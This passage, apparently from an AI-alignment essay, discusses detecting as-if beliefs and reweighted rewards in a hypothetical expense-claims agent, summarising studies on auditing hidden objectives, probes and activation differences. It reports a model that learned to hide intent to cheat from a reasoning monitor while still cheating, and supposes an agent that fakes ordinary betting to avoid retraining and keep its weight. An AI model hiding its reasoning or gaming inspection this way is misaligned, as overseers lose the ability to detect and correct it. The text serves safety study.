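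A gap like this is weak evidence of weighting, because language models often act against what they say they believe. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three image-processing models on puzzles that required gathering evidence before answering. In one, a model looks for an object by lifting one cup at a time. Before each action, it writes down which cups could still hide the object. The models had instructions to answer only once the evidence had settled the question. But when the evidence was insufficient and a model had just listed several possible answers, it still committed to one of them on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the puzzle.

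Nobody had weighted these models' rewards by world. Someone who saw only that a model chose cup 4 might conclude that it was certain about cup 4, or that it greatly disliked lifting cups. If the list the model had just written accurately reflects its beliefs, it was not certain about cup 4. But a bad habit would explain the choice as well as any preference would.

Sin and colleagues reduced the gap by training the models. Their simulator had the rules of each puzzle, so it could calculate the exact probability of every answer given what the model had seen. They rewarded the model for gathering evidence while several answers were possible and for answering once only one was left. If cups 2 and 4 remained, lifting one of them scored about −0.07 and naming cup 4 scored about −7.5, even if the object was under it. After training, the models committed to an answer on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns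 where they had insufficient evidence and had listed several answers. The main change was that the models acted on their lists, which were not consistently more accurate than before.

A weight should produce a more regular gap between the odds a model states and the odds it acts on than a bad habit does. With a weight of 100, the odds it acts on are 100 times the odds it states, for both late and punctual claims. An inspector could measure both odds for many kinds of claim and check whether the ratio holds steady. The models in this experiment listed possible answers without giving odds, so we can't tell from their results how steady the ratio would be in practice.

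Stated beliefs are also less useful if training has taught the model to leave things out. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Designers who want to check for an as-if belief later should therefore be careful about rewarding a claims agent for what it writes about audits. If they penalised it for mentioning that an audit was unlikely, it might stop mentioning this without believing it any less.

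### Looking inside the model

Designers can also examine the model itself. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed the systems that score such models would reward, including things that users wouldn't want, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, using methods that included looking for interpretable features in its activations and searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed.

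A team with the complete training records of a reweighted claims agent would have an easier task, because the records would show rewards 100 times as large for audited claims. Without the rewards, the data would be of little help, because it would consist of ordinary claims audited at the ordinary rate. The data in the experiment, by contrast, included documents about the flaws the model was learning to exploit.

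Also in 2025, Minder and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject leaves traces throughout a language model. They compared a model's internal activations before and after the training, using the first few words of unrelated text. When they added the difference back into the model's activations, the model produced text that resembled the training material. Some of the models they examined had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Mixing ordinary text into the training material removed most of the effect.

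This method might well expose a belief-altered agent, because the text it produced would be full of references to universal audits. A reweighted agent might produce text about expense claims, but so would an agent trained on the same claims with ordinary rewards. The inspector would learn what the designers had trained the model to work on, but not how they had weighted its rewards. None of these experiments used a model whose rewards depended on a condition in this way, so we don't know how visible a weight would be.

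A more direct test would be to read the model's estimate of the chance of an audit from its activations, using a simple trained classifier called a probe. If the probe gave 1% while the model's bets implied 50%, the mismatch would come from the model's utilities. However, the network might also calculate the as-if probability, since it needs that figure to choose, and a probe could detect either one. Researchers could reduce this risk by training the probe on events whose rewards are not weighted, such as whether a claim will arrive late, and then checking it on audits in the original model, where the two figures are the same.

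An agent that understands the inspection may also try to defeat it. A reweighted agent wants to keep its weight, so it has a reason to bet like an ordinary agent if it expects the inspector to retrain it for betting differently. A belief-altered agent has the same reason, because it expects that retraining would make it underestimate the chance of an audit. Tests that don't depend on the agent's choices avoid this problem.

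### What the agent could find out about itself

A reweighted agent that can read its own probabilities can do the inspector's calculation. It believes the odds of an audit are 1 to 99, yet it would risk 1.01 to win 1 on a bet that there will be one, so it must be counting audited worlds 100 times as heavily as the others. This wouldn't show that anyone had modified it, because an agent can come to care about some worlds more than others in many ways, and it can't tell from the preference alone how it arose. *Policy Alignment* describes a hypothetical agent devoted to love that gives no value to any universe where love isn't real, and so appears to ignore evidence that love isn't real.

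The agent would also have no reason to treat the weight as a mistake, because its forecasts are accurate and its choices are right by its own utility function. An agent whose utility is constant in the unaudited worlds might notice that it doesn't care what happens in 99% of the cases it handles, but it would have no wish to start caring.

An agent whose beliefs have been altered bets according to what it believes, so it finds no mismatch between the two. But it keeps overestimating how often audits will happen, and if it knew its designers could edit beliefs, it might suspect them of having done so. An agent can therefore discover a false belief in itself more easily than weighted rewards, and would want to correct only the false belief.

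Language models don't reliably notice when their actions and beliefs disagree, as the cups puzzle showed. Training that corrected this could also undo an as-if belief that developers had created deliberately. If later developers rewarded a claims agent for acting on the real odds of an audit, it would learn to skim the receipts again, and they might never find out that an earlier team had weighted its rewards to prevent this.
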